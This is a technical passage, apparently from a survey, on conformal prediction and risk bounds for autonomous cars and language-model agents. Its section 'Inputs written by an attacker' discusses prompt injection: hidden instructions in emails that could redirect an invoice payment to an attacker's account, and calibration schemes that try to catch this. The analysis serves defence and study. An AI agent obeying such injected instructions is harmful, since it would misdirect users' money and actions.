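where Q_j converts a fraction into a score, η is the common parameter and γ_j is a fixed positive exponent. If η is 0.8 and every exponent is 1, each step uses the score that 80% of its candidates fall below. This puts modules with different scoring scales on a common footing. A higher η here means less caution, so the method looks for the highest η that meets the risk limit.

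The proof of monotonicity follows the query step by step. Raising η raises every threshold. The first step starts from fixed entities, so it cannot return new links. Each later step receives no new entities and applies a stricter threshold, so it cannot return anything new either. This holds whether the query follows links, intersects sets or joins them. As η rises, the final answer set therefore gains no entities, and the share of missing answers cannot fall.

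The proof fails if a query contains "not", because losing an entity early could then add one to the answer. It also fails if a step keeps a fixed number of top-scoring candidates. A planner has the same problem. Lowering the thresholds of a detector and a predictor together can ensure that the set of possibly occupied positions only grows, but the rule "drive if the lane is not occupied" contains a "not", and braking may cause a different collision.

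For comparison, Horchidan and colleagues calibrated each step separately and divided the risk limit equally among the steps, as the union bound suggests. On three-step queries with a 90% recall target, this gave 97.6% recall but only 23% precision, so more than three quarters of the returned answers were wrong. With a 50% target, recall was still 66%. They report 96% precision for ConRAD on three-step queries from the same dataset, with 20% of links missing. That is the best result among settings with at least 60% recall, so the two precision figures may come from different recall levels.

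### Checking ConRAD's guarantee

Horchidan and colleagues write that ConRAD "strictly satisfies all risk budgets", but in the same sentence they report recall up to 4.6 percentage points below target. The largest shortfall occurred at a 70% target in a test of 500 queries. In that test, random variation in the calibration and test queries gives recall a standard deviation of at most about 2.3 points. If the standard deviation is near that maximum, chance could explain one such shortfall among dozens of comparisons. The guarantee also covers only the average over calibration sets, so individual shortfalls don't contradict it.

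The calibration procedure also has two weaknesses. First, it computes Q_j from the same 2,000 queries that it uses to choose η, although risk control requires the rule linking η to the thresholds to be fixed beforehand. With 2,000 queries, the effect is probably small. Second, it calibrates five sets of exponents and keeps the one that returns the fewest answers on other queries. This favours exponents whose calibration came out too strict by chance, which lowers recall. Choosing Q_j and the exponents on separate data, then calibrating η once at the end, would fix both problems.

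The tests also left out queries with more than 50 correct entities at an intermediate step, so the results don't cover the largest queries. Similarly, if an engineer calibrates a car only on scenes small enough to simulate, the results won't cover larger scenes.

The researchers substituted a weaker neural network and recalibrated. Recalibration kept recall no more than 1.7 points below its targets, but the best precision on three-step queries in a second dataset still fell from 93% to 70%.

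### When calibration becomes counting failures

If the engineer has already fixed the system and the nonconformity score is its own outcome, conformal prediction reduces to counting failures. Tabbara and colleagues reach this result when they calibrate their finished safety filter on the safety margins of whole trajectories. If k of N runs fail, choosing α = (k + 1)/(N + 1) places the conformal threshold at the edge between safe and failed runs. They conclude that

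P(next run is safe) ≥ (N − k)/(N + 1),

and describe the safety probability with the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1).

Conformal prediction requires a level fixed in advance, but this α depends on k, which the engineer learns only from the test. The 5% quantile of the Beta distribution is still a valid 95% lower limit on the probability of safety, because it equals one minus the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. One version of the filter failed in 2 of 50 trials. The formula gives 48/51, or 94%, for the probability of safety, but the 95% lower limit is 88%. Both numbers depend on how many trials failed, not on the size of the safety margins.

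*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) calculates how many sampled test cases a car must pass, with no failures, to be certified at a chosen confidence. The sampling omits trivial cases and those in which no car could avoid a collision. The share of cases the car is certified to pass therefore applies only to the kinds of cases sampled and is not a collision rate per road encounter.

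Learn then Test with a single setting is also just a binomial test, but it lets the engineer compare several settings on the same data and still have a valid guarantee. If simulating encounters takes little compute, it may be simpler to tune the car freely on one batch and count failures on another.

### What whole-system calibration costs

Certifying a small α still takes many encounters. Certifying one of six settings at α = 0.01%, with δ = 5% and a Bonferroni correction, takes 47,873 encounters without a collision. On real roads, each encounter can test only one setting, so the engineer would need about that many encounters for every setting tested.

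Simulation makes these numbers affordable but limits what they prove. By the union bound,

P(harm on the road) ≤ P(harm in simulation) + P(harm on the road but not in simulation).

To bound the last term at 0.01% with 95% confidence, the engineer would have to replay 29,956 real encounters in simulation and find no such disagreement. Testing the car directly would take the same number of encounters. The engineer can reuse the comparison for later software only if the simulator stays as accurate for the car's new behaviour.

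The mix of simulated encounters must also match the mix on the road, or the engineer must weight them. Aldirawi and colleagues show that weighting multiplies the main error term by W, the largest ratio of a case's frequency on the road to its frequency in the calibration data. If fog is ten times as common on the road as in the simulator, W is at least 10. Simulating more fog than the road has increases the error term much less, because those cases get small weights.

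Any change to the detector, planner or brakes can change the system-level loss, so the engineer has to calibrate again. In a component-by-component argument, the engineer can reuse the evidence for unchanged parts if they still receive the same kind of inputs. A bound on the whole system's loss also doesn't show why the system failed. Nine collisions in 1,000 encounters could come from a weak detector, slow brakes or a junction that appears too often in the data, and each needs a different fix. Logging every module's errors during the runs and building a fault tree both help find the cause.

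An engineer can also use each kind of argument to check the other. Suppose the component bounds add up to at most 0.4% per encounter, but the assembled car has nine collisions in 1,000 representative encounters. The 95% lower limit on its collision rate is 0.47%, so the engineer should look for a component bound that is wrong or a cause of harm that is missing from the fault tree.

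## Apply the guarantee to language-model planners and agents

A language-model planner turns an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" into a series of actions. Conformal prediction needs a list of candidate answers with a score for each, but a language model can phrase the same action in many ways. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced conformal prediction to this kind of planning. Its system, KnowNo, turns each planning step into a multiple-choice question and asks a person for help when the answer is unclear.

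### Planning as a multiple-choice question

The language model reads a text description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it gives each one serves as its confidence in that option. Whole sentences would be harder to compare, because longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities.

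The nonconformity score is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option. If the calibrated threshold is q, the prediction set contains every option with confidence of at least 1 − q. Suppose q is 0.8 and there are a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl, 35% to the metal bowl and 10% to the other options together, the set contains both bowls, and the robot asks which one to use. The robot acts alone only when the set contains exactly one option. If it asks and the correct option is not in the set, the person stops the robot.

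Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and required 99% confidence that the guarantee held for the calibration set they used. At α = 15%, the correction is the same as for the 400 rooms of chairs, so the threshold is the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st.

The KnowNo paper reports that its method needed 10–24% less human help than the baselines. The main baseline adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a chosen level. When a real robot arm sorted food, KnowNo asked for help in 58% of steps and this baseline in 72%. The paper describes this as a 14% reduction, so the 10–24% figures also appear to be in percentage points. Both methods planned correctly in 76% of trials, just above the 75% target, compared with 41% for a robot that never asked. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials.

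### One threshold for every step

Sorting several items takes several decisions, and each depends on the previous ones. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case. Its score is the lowest confidence that the model gives to the correct option at any of the T steps,

f = min(f₁, f₂, …, f_T),

which is the trajectory-level maximum score expressed as a confidence. Calibrating f gives a prediction set of whole plans. The robot can't compute this set in advance because it hasn't seen the later steps, but it doesn't need to. The lowest of the T confidences is at least 1 − q exactly when all of them are. A plan therefore belongs to the set of whole plans exactly when each of its steps belongs to the set for that step, and the robot can apply the same threshold one step at a time.

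The proof also has to account for closed-loop shift, because the calibration sequences contain only situations that follow correct actions, and a wrong action could lead to different ones. As long as every set contains the correct option, the robot either takes it because it is the only option in the set or learns it from the person, so it meets only the kinds of situations that the calibration data cover. It can meet others only after a set omits the correct option, and that task already counts as a failure within the rate allowed by α.

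When several actions are acceptable, for example when the user wants a soda and the table holds a Coke and a Sprite, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable option the model is most confident in. In a task with several steps, the person must also choose that option when asked, because another acceptable choice could lead to situations that the calibration data don't cover. The robot therefore lists the options in order of confidence, and the person takes the first acceptable one.

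### Completing the task and avoiding harm

KnowNo's guarantee limits the share of tasks that the robot fails to complete. It assumes that the person answers correctly, that the robot carries out each action successfully, that the text describes everything relevant in the scene, and that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. An engineer can replace the assumptions about the person and the actions with two extra terms:

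P(task fails) ≤ α + P(the person answers wrongly) + P(an action fails).

In a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the plans were correct in 87% of trials, above the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because some actions failed. Human error matters more as α falls. If a task has three steps and the robot asks for help in 58% of them, it asks about 1.7 questions per task. A person who answers 2% of questions wrongly could then cause about 3.5% of tasks to fail, more than the 1% allowed for planning errors when α is 1%.

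A failed task is also not the same as a hazard. To calculate a hazard rate, the engineer has to consider harm in both failed and completed tasks:

P(harm) = P(fails) × P(harm | fails) + P(succeeds) × P(harm | succeeds).

Bringing the wrong soda is a harmless failure, but putting the metal bowl in the microwave is dangerous and still counts as a success if the label records what the user wanted and the user asked for that bowl. Suppose 15% of tasks fail and 2% of the failures cause harm, while 0.5% of completed tasks cause harm because the instruction was unsafe. The probability of harm is then 0.73% per task. Reducing the failure rate to 1% lowers this probability only to 0.52%, because most of the harm comes from completed tasks. The labels should therefore count an option as correct only if it is both intended and safe, and the list of options should always include refusing.

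### Teams of robots

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams. In its planner, S-ATLAS, the robots choose actions in turn, and each language model receives the earlier choices. Choosing actions jointly would be impractical, because 15 robots with 28 possible actions each have about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions. A mission's score is the lowest confidence in a correct action over all robots and time steps.

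S-ATLAS was tested on 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5, it planned 94.59% of missions correctly at a 90% target and 96.57% at a 95% target. The table gives the share of individual decisions for which a robot needed human help.

| Language model | Help at 90% target | Help at 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.44% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3-8b | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2-7b | 25% | 40% |

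A mission with ten robots and five time steps has 50 decisions, so even the lowest rate means about two questions per mission.

Wang and colleagues also compared S-ATLAS with a version of KnowNo that treats two robots as one. At a 90% target, the help rate with Llama 2-7b was 29% for S-ATLAS and 88% for KnowNo. With Llama 3-8b, the rates were 8% and 30%. KnowNo makes one decision for both robots, so doubling the S-ATLAS rates gives a fairer comparison, but the doubled rates of 58% and 16% are still lower than KnowNo's.

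Each threshold came from only 30 calibration missions, which cannot support an α below 1/31, or 3.2%. S-ATLAS can also avoid asking questions by having the robots choose again in a different order until every set has one member. This could weaken the guarantee, because stopping at the first confident result favours orders in which a model is confidently wrong. The tests of success rates did not use this option. Like KnowNo, S-ATLAS assumes that the robots carry out every action without error.

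### How length defeats per-step guarantees

Some agents have a separate guarantee for each step. As with the earlier path checks, the union bound on the chance of at least one miss reaches 100% after 20 steps at α = 5% each. Even if misses are independent, all 20 sets contain the correct option only 36% of the time.

| Steps | Union bound at 5% per step | No miss, if independent | α per step for a 5% total | Cases for a finite threshold |
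|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| 5 | 25% | 77% | 1% | 99 |
| 20 | 100% | 36% | 0.25% | 399 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.6% | 0.05% | 1,999 |

Agents already run for this many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. At 50 steps, the 36% falls to 8%.

The product formula gives a valid lower bound even without independence if each step's miss probability is at most α given that all earlier steps were covered, as Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. Ordinary calibration does not guarantee this condition, because it averages over all cases, including those in which an earlier step missed.

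Another difficulty is finding a score that identifies the steps likely to fail. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. A conformal guarantee still holds when the score predicts failure poorly, but the agent has to ask for help more often.

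### Calibrating whole agent runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat a complete run as one calibration case, from the user's request through document searches and tool calls to the answer. Each step gets a risk score S_j between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

The agent returns its answer only if S is at or below a threshold. Otherwise it searches again, uses a safer tool or hands the case to a person. The loss is 1 if the agent accepts a failed run, and conformal risk control limits the average loss to α. As with whole trajectories, the steps within a run can depend on each other.

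A run also counts as a failure if an intermediate step went wrong, even if the answer looks correct. A threshold based only on the final answer can miss such errors. In one test, the researchers made the document search harder after calibration. The agent accepted a failed run in 12.2% of cases with a final-answer score and 1.0% with a score for the whole run, against a target of 8%. The two methods still intervened about equally often, in 58.8% and 58.1% of cases.

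The product makes long runs look risky. If every step has a score of 2%, the run's score is about 10% for five steps and about 64% for 50 steps. With one threshold for all lengths, the agent may reject most long runs, so calibrating short and long runs separately may be better.

The exact guarantee doesn't hold after the search system or tools change. Opoku and Banahene propose an approximate bound with a margin for such changes. In a test, the median margin was 67.5 percentage points, while the measured risk was 0.3%. A margin this large can warn an engineer that the calibration data are out of date, but it cannot support a useful hazard rate.

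An engineer who can calibrate all the modules together can use a maximum score instead. *PASC* (2026) does this for a three-stage text-analysis pipeline and achieves joint coverage 3 percentage points higher than the union bound does with sets of the same size. Li considers modules that their suppliers have already calibrated separately. In a system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, testing both modules on the same cases tightened the union bound by 13.7%. Combining the suppliers' separate guarantees with a limit on how often both modules miss tightened it by only 0.6%.

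Li also distinguishes misses from escalations, in which an agent hands a case to a person because a set doesn't have exactly one member. A set with a single wrong answer is a miss but causes no escalation, while a set with two answers, one of them correct, causes an escalation without a miss. The miss rate therefore doesn't measure how many questions the staff will have to answer.

### Bounding harmful actions

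Conformal risk control can also limit harm directly. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A separate model estimates the risk that each proposed action will cause harm, such as an unintended money transfer. The phone executes the action if the estimate is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise, another model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping.

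This limit is closer to a hazard rate than a guarantee about correct answers is, but it applies to each proposed action. With α = 1% and an average of 20 proposed actions per task, it allows an average of 0.2 harmful actions per task, or one every five tasks.

Feng and colleagues write that α = 1% means that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. That is stronger than what they prove. Blocked actions have a loss of zero but still count in the average, so the guarantee implies only

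P(harmful | executed) ≤ α / P(executed).

If the phone executes half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed ones can be harmful. This percentage does not affect the calculation of harmful actions per task, which uses all proposed actions.

*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) states this limitation clearly for a system that turns written requirements, such as "Stay in the blue region until reaching the brown region," into vehicle controllers. A language model translates each requirement ten times into temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen and when. The software groups translations with the same meaning, ranks the groups by frequency and builds a controller that satisfies the top k interpretations at once. This follows the earlier rule that a planner should be safe for every member of the set, except that the members are now possible meanings of a sentence.

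The loss is 1 if the system issues a controller and the combined requirement does not imply what the user meant. A larger k makes the requirement stricter, and if the software can't build a controller for some k, it also issues none for any larger k. The loss therefore never rises with k, as conformal risk control requires. The researchers calibrated k on 300 formal specifications and tested it on 826 others.

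| Method | Controllers issued | Issued and counted as wrong | Wrong among those issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 88.54% | 22.68% | 25.6% |
| α = 10% | 0% | 0% | none issued |
| α = 15% | 84.55% | 13.49% | 16.0% |
| α = 20% | 86.33% | 16.40% | 19.0% |
| α = 25% | 89.54% | 22.89% | 25.6% |

At α = 15%, 16.0% of the issued controllers count as wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits wrong controllers as a share of all requests. At α = 10%, the system never issues a controller. Even when it combines all ten translations, the result is satisfiable and implies the intended requirement only 82.22% of the time.

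These percentages are not collision rates, because the software adds obstacle avoidance to every requirement, whatever the language model writes. If the model of the vehicle is accurate, a mistranslation can send the vehicle to the wrong region but not into an obstacle. Keeping such constraints outside the language model can reduce the hazard rate more than lowering α would.

### When the correct answer is not on the list

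KnowNo's option E is for cases where none of the four listed actions is right. If E is in the set, the person can supply the missing action. But the robot then depends on people when the model seldom lists a valid action. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 propose four joint actions for a team. At least one was valid in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 48% for three robots and 20% for ten. Asking for ten proposals instead of four did not improve the figure for three robots.

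Question-answering systems have a similar problem. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) applies the union bound to a retrieval pipeline like the one described earlier, dividing α between finding the relevant passage and generating a correct answer from it. It considers the top 20 passages, samples 30 answers for each and groups answers with the same meaning. Choosing how to divide α on separate data made the sets 16.2% smaller on average at high coverage levels. At 90% coverage, the sets for GPT-3.5 still contained 6 to 13 different answers on average, depending on the dataset.

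The guarantee assumes that the relevant passage is among the top 20 and that a correct answer is among the 30 samples. Li and colleagues tested TRAQ only on questions that met both conditions. If 10% of real questions fail at least one, 90% coverage on the rest guarantees only 81% overall. The correctness test is also lenient, because it requires only modest word overlap with the reference answer. "Take it with aspirin" would pass if the reference were "Do not take it with aspirin."

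*Conf-Gen* (2026) deals with web tasks that have no list of answers, such as reserving a hotel. The agent makes several attempts, and calibration determines how many to keep so that at least one succeeds with the chosen probability. A single attempt succeeded about 60% of the time. The method guarantees a success probability of more than 65% with fewer than two attempts on average, and nearly 80% with more. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, so its judgments may share the agent's errors.

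One successful attempt doesn't make the others harmless, because two attempts at reserving a hotel could produce two bookings. *Conf-Gen* suggests running the attempts in a simulated environment and letting the user choose which plan to carry out. The hazard rate then depends on how well the simulation matches the real website and on whether the user recognises an unsafe plan.

### Inputs written by an attacker

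Agents also read web pages and emails that may contain hidden instructions from an attacker. These inputs are not exchangeable with calibration data, because an attacker can search for ones that work. If each attack text independently has a 1% chance of getting past a threshold, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

An average over everything the agent writes can also hide dangerous errors. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, consider an agent that pays an invoice. The text of an email may legitimately influence the payment's description but should not change the account that receives the money. In their data, only about 12% of the fields in tool calls specified a target such as an account or recipient. A 1% limit on errors over all fields therefore allows errors in up to 1%/0.12, or about 8%, of target fields. In one benchmark,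 a system had an overall error rate of 2.9%, well within its 10% limit, but let through every attack on a target field.

They solve this with a separate threshold for each kind of field, as in class-conditional calibration. With a 1% limit on target fields, the measured error rate was at most 0.3% for all six models they tested, compared with up to 21.2% for methods with a single threshold. However, these results used a score that compares each field with the attacker's goal, which a deployed system wouldn't know. Fields containing passwords and other credentials also had at most 22 calibration cases, far too few for a separate 1% limit, so the method pools rare kinds of field.

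The share of attacked inputs also affects how much protection the guarantee gives. In the benchmarks, 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked. If attackers target only 1% of fields in real use, a 1% limit on errors over all fields would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore also calibrate on attacked fields alone, which gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how common attacks are. They claim a formal guarantee only for exchangeable data or after recalibration, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps adapting to a fixed threshold.

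### Updating the model

A new language model invalidates the old threshold, even if the new model is more accurate. Suppose the old model's first choice is right 80% of the time, but its prediction sets contain the correct option 95% of the time. The new model's first choice is right 92% of the time, but it gives that choice nearly all the probability. With the old threshold, every set contains only the first choice, so the robot stops asking for help. The miss rate rises from 5% to 8%.

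Changing the data can have an even larger effect. Li tested traffic classifiers on a different dataset from the one used to calibrate them. In all 12 tests, every prediction set missed the correct class, even when the classifier's first choice was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which the system could detect without labels. The overconfident model in the previous example could not be detected this way, because a set with one member looks normal.

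Recalibration restores the guarantee but may increase the need for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, the new model tended to choose options D and E regardless of their content. After recalibration, KnowNo still met its 85% target, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86% of cases.

For KnowNo, recalibration also requires new labels, because a new model writes different options. Labelling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours. At that speed, reaching 95% confidence in an α of 0.01% would take about 300 hours of labelling for each new version of the model.

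## A worked hazard-rate argument for a braking vehicle

This case and all its numbers are invented. A car in town meets two pedestrians an hour, and each stays in view for 30 camera frames. The car has three learned modules: one detects the pedestrian, one estimates the distance, and one predicts where the pedestrian will walk. Each module outputs a prediction set for every frame.

The manufacturer permits at most one collision with a pedestrian per 10,000 hours. The car has 20,000 encounters in that time, so the target is at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter. Suppose for now that the planner always finds an action that is safe for every value in the prediction sets, and that nothing else goes wrong. Then a collision can happen only if at least one set omits the true value.

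### Calibrating frame by frame

The engineer first calibrates each module to 99% coverage per frame. An encounter produces 30 × 3 = 90 sets, so the union bound on the probability of at least one miss is 90 × 1% = 0.9, which is 18,000 times the target.

To meet the target, each set's probability of omitting the truth must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁵/90, or one in 1.8 million. A finite threshold requires at least 1,799,999 independent cases for each module. Frames from the same encounter are not independent, so each encounter supplies only one case. The modules can share recordings, but collecting them still takes 900,000 hours of driving.

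The bound is so high partly because it treats every missed frame as a collision. The car in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* starts braking as soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold, and keeps braking until it stops. It hits an obstacle only if every estimate is wrong while there is still room to stop, so

P(collision) ≤ the smallest miss probability of any of those frames.

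This holds however the errors depend on each other. If the invented car brakes in the same way, the bound at 99% coverage falls from 90% to 3%, because the chance that at least one of the three modules misses in any one frame is at most 3%. However, a single false alarm also stops the car. Unnecessary braking is harmless in the paper's model, but the paper acknowledges that in real traffic it can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

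### One score per encounter

If a car can release the brakes again, its prediction sets need to hold for the whole encounter. The engineer can use each module's largest error over the 30 frames as its score. With 99% coverage per encounter for each of the three modules, the chance that at least one misses is at most 3%. Meeting the target requires each module to miss in no more than one in 60,000 encounters, which takes at least 59,999 calibration encounters.

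If all three modules share a single score, defined as the largest weighted error of any module in any frame, then 99% coverage gives a bound of 1%. Meeting the target then requires 19,999 encounters, or 10,000 hours of driving.

The engineer also has to score encounters in which a module outputs nothing. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which calibrates motion predictions on complete trajectories, gives a trajectory an infinite score if a required prediction is missing. This is the right rule, but it is severe at such a small α. With 19,999 encounters, the threshold is the largest score, so a single pedestrian missed in one encounter makes every prediction set infinite. The engineer would need 39,999 encounters to tolerate one infinite score.

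### Counting collisions takes the same number of encounters

The manufacturer could instead drive the finished car and count collisions. If none occur in n encounters, the 95% upper limit on the collision probability meets the target when

(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁵)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires 59,914 encounters, or about 30,000 hours.

Calibrating a joint score at 95% confidence also takes 59,914 encounters. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the smallest calibration set that yields a finite threshold at a chosen confidence, and the condition is again (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. A joint score can be calibrated with 19,999 encounters, about a third as many, but the guarantee then holds only on average over calibration sets. For the one threshold that the manufacturer ships, the miss rate can exceed the target with a probability of up to 37%.

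The two numbers agree because both methods can fail in the same way. The largest calibration score is too low a threshold if larger errors occur in more than one encounter in 20,000 but, by chance, none occurred in the sample. A test without collisions is misleading if collisions are too frequent but, by chance, none occurred during the test. The averages also match, since the formula that Tabbara and colleagues derive gives a failure probability of 1/(n + 1) after n runs without a failure, which reaches the target at n = 19,999.

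The prediction set therefore saves no data and may require more than counting collisions would. The calculation allocated the entire 5 × 10⁻⁵ to misses and left nothing for emergency stops, brake failures or wrong decisions based on correct sets. If these account for half of it, the joint score needs about 120,000 encounters. A collision count includes them automatically and doesn't require anyone to label the pedestrian's true position in every frame.

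But a car whose true collision rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of completing 59,914 encounters without a collision. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* accounts for this by choosing a sample size that gives a good system an 80% chance of passing. For the car in this example, the same calculation requires about 389,000 encounters and permits up to 12 collisions. Conformal calibration has no pass mark, so an unlucky calibration sample or a weak module leads to larger prediction sets, and the car brakes more often.

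### What the prediction set is good for

The joint score's advantage is that the manufacturer can reuse it. The claim that the sets omit the truth in at most one encounter in 20,000 does not refer to a planner, so it supports any planner that is safe for every member of the sets. If the manufacturer releases four planners, counting collisions takes about 240,000 clean encounters in total, while the joint calibration still takes 59,914. Reuse works only if the new planner leaves the modules' inputs unchanged or the calibration already covers the views that planner will produce.

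Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, give up this reuse to make a more direct claim. Their planner chooses among 15 trajectories, and they estimate how much clearance the chosen one will leave over the next four seconds. They then calibrate how far the estimate exceeds the real clearance. The guarantee covers the planner's choice as well as the predictions, so a new planner needs a new calibration.

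They used 150 recorded driving sessions for calibration and 150 for testing. At α = 10%, estimating clearance from a single predicted future required a correction of 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of the chosen trajectories still had a guaranteed clearance of zero or more. When they averaged the worst of several predicted futures instead, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3%. The better score made the guarantee more useful, but α was still 10%. With 150 calibration sessions, the smallest α that gives a finite threshold is about 0.66%, roughly 130 times the target here. The researchers measured clearance against recorded traffic, which cannot react to the car, and they claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving.

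### Taking credit for harmless misses

Suppose the engineer can show that at most 2% of encounters with a miss end in a collision. Then

P(collision) ≤ α × 2%,

and α can rise to 0.25%. A finite threshold now needs only 399 encounters, or 200 hours of driving.

As before, 399 is the minimum for an average guarantee. The 2% is also an estimate and could be wrong. For 95% confidence overall, the engineer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each factor. This requires 1,474 calibration encounters and 183 independent misses, none of which leads to a collision.

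Collecting 183 natural misses would take at least 73,000 encounters, which is more than counting collisions would take, so the engineer has to replay or inject misses that match real ones. The engineer has to repeat this test for each new planner, but the calibration of the modules remains valid.

### How random error injection can mislead

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how much the choice of injected errors matters. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights and altered its perception system's output in about half of them. Overall, the errors tripled the odds of a collision, but the effect varied widely.

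| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to no injection |
|---|---|
| First crossing car missed, or a phantom in its place | 6.09 |
| Third crossing car missed, or a phantom in its place | 0.24 |
| Any error, injected with 5% probability | 1.00 |
| Any error, injected with 50% probability | 8.53 |
| Any error, intermittent | 2.34 |
| Any error, permanent | 3.86 |

Errors injected with 5% probability caused no additional collisions but reduced the average minimum distance to other cars from 8.62 metres to about 7.05. An engineer who counted only collisions might have called these errors harmless. The exact ratios apply only to one junction and a deliberately simple controller, but they show that P(harm | miss) depends on the mix of injected errors, so a mix chosen for convenience can give almost any value.

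Random injection can also overlook rare but dangerous errors. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), none of the random single faults led to a hazard, while a targeted search found 561 critical faults. The search cannot supply the 2% either, because it looks for the worst faults without measuring how often they occur. A random sample of recorded misses, replayed in simulation, is better evidence for the rate. A targeted search can help find kinds of miss that the recordings lack.

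Suppose 90% of the invented car's real misses last one or two frames and do no harm. The other 10% last for the whole encounter, and half of these end in a collision. The true P(harm | miss) is then 5%. An engineer who drops frames at random will almost never create a miss that lasts 30 frames, so 183 injections could easily produce no collisions. At α = 0.25%, the collision rate could be 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, or one collision per 4,000 hours.

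### What each argument supports

The table shows how many recorded encounters are needed to meet the target. With the smaller number, a claim holds on average over calibration sets or tests, and with the larger number, it holds with 95% confidence. All the claims assume that the recorded encounters are independent and representative of those on the road.

| Method | Encounters, on average | Encounters, 95% confidence | Further assumptions | Claim |
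|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets for single frames | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | None for the claim about sets | "Each module's set omits the truth in at most 1 frame in 1.8 million." |
| One score per module | 59,999 | 245,659 | None for the claim about sets | "Each module's sets omit the truth in at most 1 encounter in 60,000." |
| One joint score | 19,999 | 59,914 | None for the claim about sets | "At least one set omits the truth in at most 1 encounter in 20,000." |
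| Joint score with credit for harmless misses | 399, if the 2% is known | 1,474, plus 183 tested misses without a collision | The planner is safe for every member, and tested misses match real ones | "This planner, using these sets, hits a pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 20,000." |
| Counting collisions | 19,999 | 59,914 without a collision | The software does not change | "This car hits a pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 20,000." |

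A claim about prediction sets implies a claim about collisions only if the rest of the car works and the planner always finds an action that is safe for every member of the set.

### Checks for a reviewer

- Count encounters, not frames. The 60,000 encounters needed for separate module scores contain 1.8 million frames, but they are still only 60,000 independent cases. Used for frame-by-frame sets, they give a bound of about 0.15% per encounter, 30 times the target.

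- Compare the sample size with 1/α − 1. If a smaller sample produced a finite threshold, the engineer must have assumed something about the distribution of errors. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* describes one such method, which adds a margin to an ordinary quantile. The margin depends on constants, such as a lower limit on the density of the errors, that engineers can rarely calculate.

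- Find out which encounters the engineer left out, especially those in which a module gave no output. Chang and Ahmed kept only moments with a moving road user nearby. That is legitimate, but a hazard rate based on such data must count only those moments.

- Add up the whole budget. Misses, emergency stops and other causes must together stay within 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the permitted errors in all the estimates must sum to at most 5%. This includes the estimate of two encounters an hour. If the true figure is three, the collision count needs 89,871 clean encounters instead of 59,914.

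- Check that the engineer fixed the modules, score weights and filters before calibration. If the guarantee covers the planner's choices, this applies to the planner and its fallback too.

- Read the planner's logs for encounters in which it found no safe action or used only part of a set.

- Ask for results by location. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately, the correction for a single predicted future was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh and 2.70 metres in Singapore. With 50 sessions per city, chance may explain part of the difference, but a pooled threshold does not guarantee the same coverage in both places.

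- Compare the tested misses with real ones, and check that the engineer used the current planner and threshold. If there are no records of this, replace the 2% with 100%.
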